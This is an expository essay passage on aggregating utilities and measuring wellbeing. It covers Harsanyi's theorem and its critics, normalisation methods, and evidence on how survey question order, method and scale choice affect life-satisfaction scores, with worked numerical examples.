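Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe one person at a time. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that they can be added up across people. He assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries and a planner's overall ranking all satisfy the axioms. He also assumed the Pareto principle: if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. It follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later economists supplied several other proofs.

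In a two-person example, the status quo gives Ann and Ben a utility of 0 each, outcome P gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and outcome Q gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. The planner's utilities for these three outcomes are 0, 2 and 3. A fourth outcome gives Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.3.

1. Build a lottery with a 40% chance of P, a 30% chance of Q and a 30% chance of the status quo. Its expected utility is 0.4 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben.
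2. Both people are therefore indifferent between the lottery and the outcome, so by the Pareto principle the planner must be indifferent too.
3. The lottery's expected utility for the planner is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.7, so the outcome is also worth 1.7.

The same method works for other outcomes, so the planner's utility is always twice Ann's plus three times Ben's. If an outcome gives each of them a utility of 0.8, the percentages would add up to more than 100, but we can first mix the outcome with an equal chance of the status quo, which lowers both utilities to 0.4.

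The result still holds approximately if the planner violates the Pareto principle slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the violations never exceed some fixed amount, the planner's utility is always within half that amount of a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The theorem does depend on everyone agreeing about probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. They can make a bet in which the winner gains 1 unit of utility and the loser loses 2. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both want to bet, and the Pareto principle favours letting them. But total utility falls by 1 whether or not it rains. Beliefs about whether a policy will work differ at least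 as much as beliefs about rain, so a planner who applies the theorem has to pick one set of probabilities and sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers.

Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. The 2 and the 3 in the example came from the planner's own ranking, and different planners could satisfy all the premises with different weights. The weights don't show whom the planner favours, because multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the planner's ranking unchanged. In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi against other criticisms but accepts this one. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an anonymity condition, which makes the weights equal, but the condition makes sense only if a utility of 0.7 already means the same for Ann as for Ben.

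### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem is about the wrong quantity. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent people's preferences between lotteries, but utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, and the axioms don't ensure that equal differences in utility correspond to equal differences in wellbeing.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their wellbeing. One option gives Ann a wellbeing of 9 and Ben 1, and another gives Ann 4 and Ben 5. Total wellbeing is 10 under the first option and 9 under the second, so a utilitarian picks the first. But total utility is 3 + 1 = 4 under the first and 2 + 2.24 = 4.24 under the second. A planner who follows Harsanyi with equal weights therefore picks the second, and is in effect using a rule that gives priority to the worse off.

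John Weymark added that representing people's preferences by expected utilities is only a convention, so it means little that the planner's formula is a sum. Ann's and Ben's expected utilities are all positive here, so we can square them without changing how either person ranks the lotteries. The planner's formula then becomes a sum of the square roots of the new numbers instead of a plain sum. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) distinguishes this point from Sen's.

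Harsanyi never really answered Sen's question. He replied that a planner who maximises a sum of these utilities is a utilitarian in practice, and that refusing to call the utilities welfare only disguises this. He is partly right, because anyone who accepts his premises and weights the two utilities equally must choose the second option in the example, whatever they call the numbers. But a utilitarian who thinks Ann and Ben are too cautious for their own good can reject the Pareto principle for lotteries, and then isn't bound by the theorem.

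The philosopher John Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another. If we don't, Sen's separate quantity of wellbeing may not exist. Broome and Mathias Risse have defended Harsanyi using measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he finds their proposal inadequate as a normative argument.

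Greaves tentatively concludes that people who talked about wellbeing before decision theory hadn't settled on one scale for it. She compares wellbeing to the size of cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. A cube with twice the side length has four times the face area and eight times the volume. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to choose a scale for wellbeing that fits the existing order and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale.

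Critics who want a different scale have to say where it comes from, and Greaves knows of only three proposals that don't start from gambles. All have problems:

- A hedonist could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. This requires hedonism to be true and the number of levels between any two states to be finite.
- A hedonist could use whatever physical quantity turns out to produce happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Nobody yet knows whether there is a suitable one.
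- If a life's goodness were the sum of separate contributions from health, housing, education and so on, the sum itself would fix a scale. But these goods seem to interact. A large house, for example, may be worth less to someone too ill to use it.

Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi without redefining wellbeing. They start with a utilitarian who, like Bentham, ranks certain outcomes by total wellbeing, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, a weighted sum of gambling utilities must then give the same ranking. They prove that, if the range of outcomes is wide enough, the two sums can agree only if each person's wellbeing and gambling utility differ at most in their zero point and unit. Gambling utilities equal to the square root of wellbeing would fail this test. Giving Ann 9 units of wellbeing and Ben 1 produces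 the same total as giving them 5 each, but the square roots add up to 4 in the first case and 4.47 in the second.

Given Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument, a utilitarian facing Sen's objection can either accept that preferences over gambles reveal wellbeing or give up one of Harsanyi's premises about risk. The argument still leaves the weights open, and it won't persuade someone who thinks people misjudge risks to their own welfare.

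### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a planner should not have to satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney and only one is available. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The table adds a third case, in which a coin toss decides whether both get a kidney or neither does.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
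| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the kidney to Ann | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for one kidney | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both or neither | Ann 1, Ben 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An impartial planner thinks it equally good for Ann or Ben to get the only kidney. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets it. By independence, we can replace "Ben gets it" with "Ann gets it" without making the coin toss better or worse. Ann then gets the kidney however the coin lands, so the coin toss can't be better than giving it to her outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

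Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who decide for others should be at least as rational as when they decide for themselves. He also argued that birth is already a kind of lottery for social positions, and that this doesn't make inherited privilege any fairer. A further problem is that a planner who always prefers tossing a coin to a certain award would want to toss again after the coin landed in Ann's favour, since giving her the kidney would then be a certain award and another toss would give Ben a chance. The natural reply is that Ben has already had his chance, but then the way the kidney was awarded matters as well as who got it.

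If so, the planner can include fairness in the description of the outcome. Suppose that being passed over without a fair chance lowers Ben's utility by 0.1. Giving the kidney to Ann now totals 0.9 and the coin toss totals 1, so the coin toss ranks higher under Harsanyi's sum without breaking any axiom. If Ben's utility doesn't fall, because he doesn't mind or never finds out, a planner who still cares about fairness has to count fairness separately.

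The third option, "both or neither", gives Ann and Ben the same prospects as the coin toss for one kidney, so the Pareto principle requires the planner to be indifferent between the two options. But Ann and Ben always end up equal under "both or neither" and never do under the coin toss. Greaves notes that this gives people who value equality for its own sake a reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries.

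### Comparing one person with another

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that economists have no scientific way to compare satisfaction between people. He retold a story in which a British official in India explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this claim, but he could think of no observation that would refute it. He supported treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but as a moral assumption rather than a finding. Hammitt (2026) similarly concludes that analysts must use judgement to weight the costs and benefits of policies, because there is no objective method for comparing wellbeing between people.

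Harsanyi thought that people compare welfare between individuals by imagining themselves in someone else's place. This involves extended preferences, which are between being one person, with that person's circumstances *and tastes*, and being another, rather than between outcomes for oneself. For example, someone might prefer being Ann, who loves music and has lost her hearing, to being Ben, who hates his job. If an observer's extended preferences over gambles on whose life to live satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they put everyone's welfare on one scale.

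Harsanyi then asked what an observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being anybody. The observer's expected utility is average welfare, so between the earlier options X and Y they would pick X, which also has the higher total welfare. Rawls proposed a similar thought experiment but argued that people would follow the worst-off rule and pick Y.

This method gives a common unit only if observers agree. Harsanyi thought they would if they knew enough about how biology and upbringing shape people's preferences. Broome objected that explaining a preference is different from sharing it. Two observers may know exactly why Ann came to love music and still disagree about how bad it is to be Ann without her hearing. If one of them gives Ann's gains twice as much weight as the other does, they'll calculate different totals.

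### Scaling everyone to a common range or variance

A planner could avoid these disputes by applying the same statistical rule to everybody. The simplest is range normalisation, which scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer variance normalisation, which rescales each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of their spread around the average. They write mainly about weighing moral theories against each other, but the mathematics is the same for people.

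Suppose a council has a vacant plot and four possible uses for it. Ann's and Ben's scores for these uses both run from 0 to 10, so they already have a common range. We can give them a common variance by dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 3.74 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

| Use of the plot | Ann | Ben | Total with a common range | Total with a common variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
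| Pool | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.67 |
| Park | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2.53 |
| Playground | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Car park | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.07 |

The council builds the park if it scales the scores to a common range, but the pool if it scales them to a common variance. Ben's scores are all at one extreme or the other, so they vary more than Ann's over the same range, and equalising the variance shrinks his scores relative to hers.

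Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such rules by whether they give everyone an equal say. They reject a common range because it gives too much influence to anyone who, like Ben, sorts the options into two extreme groups. Their formal arguments tentatively support a common variance. Sen had earlier doubted that any such rule is uniquely fair, because setting the worst option at 0 and making each person's scores add up to 1 seems just as fair.

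Common-variance totals can also depend on options that nobody would choose. If the council drops the car park, the standard deviations become 4.32 for Ann and 4.71 for Ben. The totals are then 2.31 for the pool and 2.58 for the park, so the park wins. With all four options available, Ben could also make the park win by claiming that the playground is worth 0 to him, which raises the park's total to 2.84. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by one of the collaborators on this work, reports that every normalisation of this kind is open to lying and depends on irrelevant options, unless it lets one person dictate or sometimes picks an option that is worse for everyone.

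Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would calculate the variance over all the choices a person might ever face, instead of only the four options being compared. This prevents the ranking from changing when the available options change, and it lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. But they admit that this method is much harder to use, because nobody knows how a park compares with everything else that could happen to Ben.

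Equal influence is also different from equal welfare. If Ann is in severe pain and Ben is mildly bored, the best treatment may do far more for her than the best entertainment does for him, and giving both people the same range over those options hides the difference. Normalisation would measure welfare only if it found true comparisons, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it does that, replaces true comparisons with fairer ones, or fills a gap where no true comparison exists.

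### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as a unit of welfare. Psychologists call this a just-noticeable difference, and usually define it as the smallest change a person detects correctly 75% of the time. For example, most people can't tell a cup of coffee with no sugar from one with a single grain, or one grain from two, but they can tell no sugar from a spoonful.

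*Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) assumes that a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold. Ordinary choices then give more than a ranking, because counting the thresholds between options gives an approximate cardinal scale without any gambles. If Ann's threshold is 2 and Ben's is 1, a gain of 6 for Ann is three thresholds, and a loss of 4 for Ben is four.

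To combine these scales, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that if a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person does. A change that Ann barely notices must therefore be barely noticeable to society, and the same is true for Ben. So a noticeable step counts equally for everyone, and they prove that society must divide each person's utility by that person's threshold and add up the results. In the example, society gains three steps and loses four, so it rejects the change.

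This often matches common intuitions. A poor person notices a loss of $100 more than a rich person does, and a disabled person notices each extra 100 metres from the car park. But the unit gives more weight to people with finer perception. A wine expert who can distinguish twenty levels of quality between the worst and best bottles would count for four times as much as a guest who can distinguish five, even if both enjoy the best bottle equally. The 75% threshold is also a convention. If raising it to 90% cuts Ann's steps to a half but Ben's to a third, the exchange rate between their welfare changes.

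### What a survey score would have to match

A survey score could stand in for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only if people's answers matched the gambles they would take. Suppose someone at 4 on a life satisfaction scale is offered a gamble that would move them to either 8 or 2. If the scores are utilities, the person should accept whenever the chance of 8 is above one third, because a one-third chance of 8 and a two-thirds chance of 2 average 4. If the person insists on at least a 50% chance, the steps on the survey scale don't match the steps in utility. For someone who agrees with Sen, this mismatch is no problem in itself, but the planner then has to assume that people use introspection to space their answers evenly. In either case, adding up the scores also requires a reason to give everyone's points equal weight.

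Extended preferences could supply that reason if informed observers agreed that moving from 5 to 6 as Ann is worth as much as moving from 5 to 6 as Ben.

The Cantril ladder comes closest to a common range, because it defines 0 and 10 as the worst and best possible lives for the respondent. Even if everyone follows this instruction, the planner must assume that the difference in welfare between those two lives is the same for everybody, or that fairness requires treating it as the same. If an incurable illness limits how good Ben's life could be, his ten steps may cover less welfare than Ann's.

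Variance normalisation requires each person's ratings of all the lives they might have had, but in ordinary surveys respondents rate only the life they have. An analyst could instead use the variation in a person's answers over the years, but this would magnify small changes for someone whose life has been steady.

A score can be used as a count of noticeable differences only if each point contains the same number of them for everyone. If Ann can distinguish thirty levels of satisfaction between 0 and 10 and Ben can distinguish ten, each point contains three noticeable differences for Ann and one for Ben.

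## How far wellbeing scores change with repetition, question order and survey method

A wellbeing score would be a poor objective if people's answers changed when their lives had not, even if a point represented the same amount of welfare for every respondent. Researchers look for such changes by asking the same people the same question twice and by randomly varying how they ask it.

### Asking the same question twice

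A test-retest study treats each answer as a stable part plus random noise. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the answers correlate only because of the stable part, so their correlation equals the question's reliability.

Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two life satisfaction scores was 0.59, which on the simplest reading means that 41% of the variation in these scores is noise. The women also kept diaries of how they had felt. Krueger and Schkade used these diaries to calculate net affect, which is positive feelings minus negative ones, weighted by how long each episode lasted. The correlation between the two net affect scores was 0.64.

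When people are interviewed twice, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the question look more reliable than it is. Real changes between the interviews make it look less reliable, and this probably matters more for net affect because people's feelings can change from day to day.

Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack considered the correlations between repeated answers to the same wellbeing question worryingly low. They reported correlations that were usually around 0.4, and no higher than 0.6 even when an interviewer repeated the question within an hour. Ulrich Schimmack replies on his blog, Replication Index, that 0.6, give or take 0.2, is typical of any single survey question. He cites a 2005 meta-analysis he wrote with Shigehiro Oishi, in which a scale made up of several questions had a reliability above 0.8 over a month. Schimmack seems right that wellbeing questions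 are not unusually unreliable. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (King and Jenke, 2026) reports that, across a wide range of topics, about a quarter of respondents change their answer when they face the same two-option question again, compared with the half who would change if everyone answered at random.

Noise of this size makes one person's score hard to interpret. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.59, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.41, or about 1.3 points. The score of someone whose life has not changed will then differ by two points or more between two interviews about a quarter of the time. But in the average of 1,000 people, the noise shrinks to about 0.04 of a point.

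An evaluator can therefore deal with most of the noise by interviewing about 1.7 times as many people as a perfect measure would require. (Picking the highest of many noisy estimates causes a separate problem.) But noise also makes effects look smaller when evaluators report them in standard deviations, as they often do for therapy. With the numbers above, a real gain of one point is 0.5 standard deviations. Without the noise, it would be 0.65, because the standard deviation would be only 1.54 points. Two trials can therefore report different effects for the same improvement because one used a noisier questionnaire.

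### Gallup's political questions

In January 2008 the polling company Gallup began phoning 1,000 Americans a day to ask about their health and wellbeing. Because it was an election year, interviewers asked political questions, such as whom the respondent would vote for, immediately before the Cantril ladder. The average score moved in ways that events couldn't explain. Deaton, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), notes that the largest jump in three years came on 6 April 2009, when the main news was an earthquake in Italy and the American defence budget. He estimates that income per head would have to more than double to produce a real rise of that size.

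The explanation was the questionnaire. From 6 January 2009, Gallup stopped asking a randomly chosen half of its respondents the political questions. Those who were still asked them placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the other half in Deaton's analysis, and 0.67 lower in Deaton and Stone (2016), *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*. On the day of Barack Obama's inauguration, Gallup asked neither half any political questions, and the gap was only 0.15, which could easily be chance with about 500 people in each half.

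On 6 April Gallup added a buffer question between the political questions and the ladder, asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal life. The gap fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1, which accounts for that day's jump. The World Happiness Report (2013) puts the reduction at over 80%, but warns that a buffer question can introduce its own bias, because people who have just thought about their personal life may give more weight to family and relationships when they judge their life as a whole.

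Deaton compares the effect of the political questions with that of the financial crisis. In his data, unemployed people scored 0.82 of a rung below people in full-time work, and a 5% loss of income went with a score about 0.02 lower. He assumes that unemployment rose by five percentage points and incomes fell by 5%, the largest changes consistent with the data. The average score should then have fallen by 0.05 × 0.82 + 0.02 = 0.06. With the effect of the political questions removed, it fell by 0.08, from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. Scores dropped further in between, but Deaton considers even the largest drop small compared with the effect of the political questions. To lower the average by 0.6 through unemployment alone, about three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs.

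An error of this size would outweigh the effects estimated in most policy appraisals. At the British value of £15,920 per WELLBY, an analyst who treated a spurious 0.6-point drop lasting a year as real would record a loss of about £9,550 per person.

### Repairing the data

Gallup asked everyone it interviewed in 2008 political questions first, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Deaton and Gallup's analysts instead used two questions about standard of living from much later in the interview. They measured the relationship between these answers and ladder scores among people in 2009 who had heard no political questions, then used it to estimate scores for 2008.

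The political questions had also affected later answers. People who heard them were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though about 16 other questions came in between, so Deaton added a second correction. Gallup's own revision raised the average ladder score for 2008 from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%.

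Gallup concluded that the broad trends had not changed, since 2008 was still the worst year on record. Deaton found that Americans had more than recovered from the crisis by spring 2009 in the raw data, while unemployment was still rising, but had not fully recovered by the end of 2010 in his corrected data. Gallup and Deaton are both right, but a government using the raw data to judge whether its recovery policies had worked would have got the wrong answer.

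The corrected figures are also less certain than the experiment's results. Gallup's method gave good estimates for people in 2009 and 2010 whose unaffected scores Gallup already had, but nobody can check it directly for 2008. The adjustment of 0.3 of a rung is only about half the gap in the experiment.

### Why a control group only partly solves the problem

Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect of a political question among 4,500 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and in a nationally representative sample of 906. They also tested three ways to remove the effect, using buffer questions or text that redirected attention. Only one worked in the Mechanical Turk sample, and it failed in the representative sample. A buffer question may therefore not work in other surveys as it did in Gallup's.

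A randomly chosen control group helps separate a programme's effect from the effect of question order. Suppose a programme raises life satisfaction from 5.0 to 5.5, but the follow-up survey begins with political questions that lower everyone's score by 0.6. Participants then average 4.9, and an evaluator who looks only at them will conclude that the programme did harm. If a control group answers the same survey, its average falls from 5.0 to 4.4, and the difference between the groups is still 0.5.

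This works only if the questions affect both groups equally. Deaton and Stone found that asking about the direction of the United States lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of that direction. The political questions also shifted the comparison between age groups in favour of older people, and could raise the scores of African Americans. A programme that improved people's opinion of the country would therefore look better than it should, because the question would lower the scores of fewer participants. A grant-maker comparing a programme for pensioners with one for students could also favour one of them because of the questionnaire.

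Questions on related topics can also cause order effects. In *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, an experiment with university students, asking about satisfaction with particular areas of life before asking about life overall raised the average overall score and reduced the spread of answers. The paper treats this as an improvement in reliability and validity, because the students had thought about more of what matters to them. That may be right, but an evaluator who adds those questions halfway through a study will record a rise in satisfaction that the programme did not cause.

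### Weather and mood

In 1983 Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people they phoned on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives than people they phoned on sunny days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer mentioned the weather first, apparently because people then realised why they felt gloomy and made allowances for it. The study became a standard example of the idea that people have no settled view of how their lives are going and make up an answer from whatever is on their minds.

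Later research has not supported the weather effect. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans over five years. Most kinds of weather made no detectable difference, and the effects they found were tiny. Researchers have also retested the broader claim that mood changes how people judge their lives, in nine studies with 118 to 401 participants each. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than in earlier research.

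Deaton's data fit this pattern. Americans reported better moods and less stress at weekends, but their average ladder score barely changed across the week. The test-retest results also count against the strongest version of the theory, in which people build their answers entirely from passing thoughts, because two answers a fortnight apart would then hardly correlate. As *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues, earlier questions can influence a judgement that also draws on stable information.

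News may still affect the scores. The corrected ladder rose and fell with the American stock market, with a correlation of 0.46 in daily data, although Deaton points out that most Americans had no financial interest in it. He thinks these movements probably had very little to do with wellbeing, though they may have captured people's reasonable fears for their future. An evaluator can interview participants and controls in the same weeks, so that both groups have heard the same news.

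### Interviewers, phones and web forms

People give higher wellbeing scores over the phone than face to face, according to research reviewed in the OECD's 2025 guidelines. Scores from web surveys are generally lower than those from either kind of interview, though the difference may be small and is not always statistically significant. A wish to seem cheerful to an interviewer could explain the lower web scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why people give higher scores over the phone than in person.

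The web results matter because many statistical offices have moved interviews online to save money, and the shift sped up after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Suppose phone scores are 0.3 of a point higher than web scores, and an office raises the share of people who answer online from 20% to 60%. Even if nothing changed in people's lives, the national average would fall by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of a point, twice the fall that Deaton predicted from the financial crisis.

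Subtracting the average web score from the average phone score doesn't give the right correction, because people who choose to answer online may be younger than those who prefer the phone, or differ in other ways. Randomly assigning people to a method avoids this problem. The OECD still considers face-to-face interviews with printed answer cards ideal, but accepts mixed methods as good practice. It asks statistical offices to collect enough information to estimate the effect of the method, and to publish the result.

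Much of the best evidence on order and context effects comes from the United States. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* (Smith, Frieling and colleagues, 2025) reviews concerns that wellbeing research in general relies too heavily on wealthier countries. A charity that surveys patients in Uganda or Zambia would be unwise to correct its scores for these effects using American data.

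### The ladder and life satisfaction

Deaton suggests that the Cantril ladder may be a purer measure of how people judge their lives than a life satisfaction question, because the word "satisfaction" may prompt people to report how they feel at that moment. He doubts that the ladder is unusually sensitive to context, since the political questions also affected answers about living standards and stress much later in the interview. The effect on stress was fairly small (1.7 percentage points), and reports of happiness, smiling and enjoyment did not change significantly.

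People who score high on the ladder question also tend to score high on life satisfaction questions. *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* notes that ladder scores correlate highly with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a widely used set of several questions. But a high correlation doesn't make two questions interchangeable. If everyone placed themselves half a point lower on the ladder than on a satisfaction scale, the correlation would be perfect. Yet an evaluator who switched from the satisfaction scale to the ladder during a study would record a loss of half a point per person, even if nobody's wellbeing had changed.

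The answer scale can also affect scores. The OECD recommends numbers from 0 to 10 with words only at the two ends, because labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently. Numbers also encourage people to treat the steps as equal, but this does not show that they are. An organisation adopting the recommended wording should run the old and new versions at the same time on separate parts of its sample, to measure how much the change shifts its scores.

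### Momentary and remembered feelings

In an experiment published in 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

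Kahneman explained this choice by the peak-end rule. People remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its final moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds of both trials and 6 for the long trial's extra 30 seconds. The remembered pain is (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the short trial and (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 for the long one. The total pain, summed over each second, is 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 for the long one. An optimiser would therefore choose the long trial if it minimised remembered pain and the short trial if it minimised total pain.

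Test-retest studies can't show whether total pain or remembered pain is the right objective to minimise. People might report their memories with perfect consistency even if those memories leave out the extra 30 seconds of pain. A hedonist would minimise total pain, while someone who cares about what people would choose might accept remembered pain as the objective, or might think the choice was a mistake.

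The OECD recommends measuring feelings by asking about a period of 24 hours or less. Because feelings vary over the week, it also advises spreading interviews across all seven days. Mental health questionnaires usually cover the past two or four weeks because they are meant to detect persistent symptoms. Therapy evaluations that use depression scores therefore require people to recall a longer period than a diary does.

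The choice between feelings and life evaluation can also change policy conclusions. In 2010 Kahneman and Deaton reported that Americans' life evaluations kept rising with income, while their daily feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. A 2023 reanalysis by Matthew Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that feelings levelled off only among the least happy people. After the financial crisis, at the end of 2010, the average ladder score was slightly lower than at the start of 2008, and worry and stress were more common. But Deaton found that the share of people reporting a lot of enjoyment had risen by 1.4 percentage points, so a government maximising that measure would have recorded a slight improvement.

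### What to hold fixed and what to randomise

The OECD recommends asking wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income, politics, employment, crime or discrimination. It makes some allowance for long-running surveys, where moving the questions could disrupt the data. The table combines the OECD's advice with precautions based on the experiments above. "Participants" are people in the programme being evaluated, and "controls" are the people the evaluator compares them with.

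| Part of the survey | Hold fixed | Randomise or spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Keep the exact question, the 0 to 10 scale and the labels at its ends. | Before changing the wording, give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample. |
| Order | Put general questions before specific ones, after neutral items such as age, and use the same introductory text. | If a sensitive question has to come first, leave it out for a random half. |
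| Survey method | Use the same method, or the same mix of methods, for participants and controls. | Assign some people at random to phone, web or face-to-face interviews, and publish the difference. |
| Timing | Survey in the same season each year, and keep the recall period the same. | Spread interviews over all days of the week, and interview participants and controls in the same weeks. |
| Interviewers | Give them all the same script and training. | Assign them at random to participants and controls. |
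| Respondents | Interview the people themselves, never relatives on their behalf. | For a national survey, draw a random sample of at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000 or more. |
| Reliability | Repeat the identical question after about two weeks. | Choose at random whom to interview again. |

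## Whether the steps on a wellbeing scale are equal

Even if a government keeps a survey's wording, order and method fixed for decades, it may not know whether moving from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9. That depends on the reporting function, the rule by which a person turns an inner state into a number. Satisfaction presumably varies by small degrees, but a 0 to 10 question allows only eleven answers, so respondents have to divide their possible feelings into eleven bands. If the bands are equally wide, the reporting function is linear, and one point means the same amount of satisfaction anywhere on the scale. If someone saves 9 and 10 for a nearly perfect life and uses 5 to 8 for small differences between ordinary ones, their reporting function is non-linear, and the step from 8 to 9 is larger than the step from 5 to 6. The steps could be unequal even if all respondents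 used the scale in the same way, which is doubtful.

### How a change of scale can reverse a ranking

Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5. If the step from 7 to 8 is as large as three ordinary steps, the people at 8 should count as 10. The second town's average is then 6.5, which is higher than the first town's. Both scales put people in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers alone which scale is right.

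*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that a change of scale can reverse almost any comparison of two groups' average happiness. It focuses on surveys with a few verbal answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Each answer covers a range of feelings, and the survey doesn't show where in that range a respondent is. Without further assumptions, we can say that group A is happier than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Real surveys practically never meet these conditions, because a large sample of either group includes people who give each answer.

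Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each group. In an example from an earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2014), 20% of people in group A are not too happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy. In group B, the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. If we set the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1, the bell curve that fits A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The curve for B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. B is happier on average, but its curve is wider, so the least happy 13% of B are less happy than the least happy 13% of A.

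Replacing each level of happiness h with −e^(−2h) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the lower end of the scale, where B does worse. The averages become −0.75 for A and −0.77 for B, so A now ranks as happier. In general, if happiness has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of −e^(−ah) is −e^(−aμ + a²σ²/2). The larger a is, the more the spread matters compared with the mean, and in this example the ranking switches at a = 1.75. If the happier group has the narrower curve, we can use e^(ah) instead, which stretches the upper end. One of these changes of scale can reverse the ranking unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal, and two estimates from real data almost never are.

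The paper's empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018), applies this method to nine well-known areas of happiness research. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries if we stretch the upper end of the scale until happiness is about as skewed as American wealth, and last if we stretch the lower end by the same amount. Assuming normal distributions, one percentage point of unemployment lowers average life satisfaction in 14 European countries as much as 1.73 points of inflation do. Mildly stretching the upper end cuts this ratio to 1.0, and mildly stretching the lower end raises it to about 2.1. A central bank that used life satisfaction to weigh unemployment against inflation would set different policies in the three cases.

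Bond and Lang hope that researchers can agree on which scales are plausible, and they don't conclude that happiness surveys are worthless. They also point out that a scale chosen to preserve one finding may overturn another.

### When no reversal is possible

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, work out when a reversal can happen. They mainly consider a simpler change of scale, in which an analyst gives each answer a new value but still treats everyone who gives the same answer alike. The average score is then the value of the lowest answer plus, for each step, the size of the step times the share of people above it. So when we compare two groups:

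difference in averages = sum over all steps of (size of step × difference in the share of people above it)

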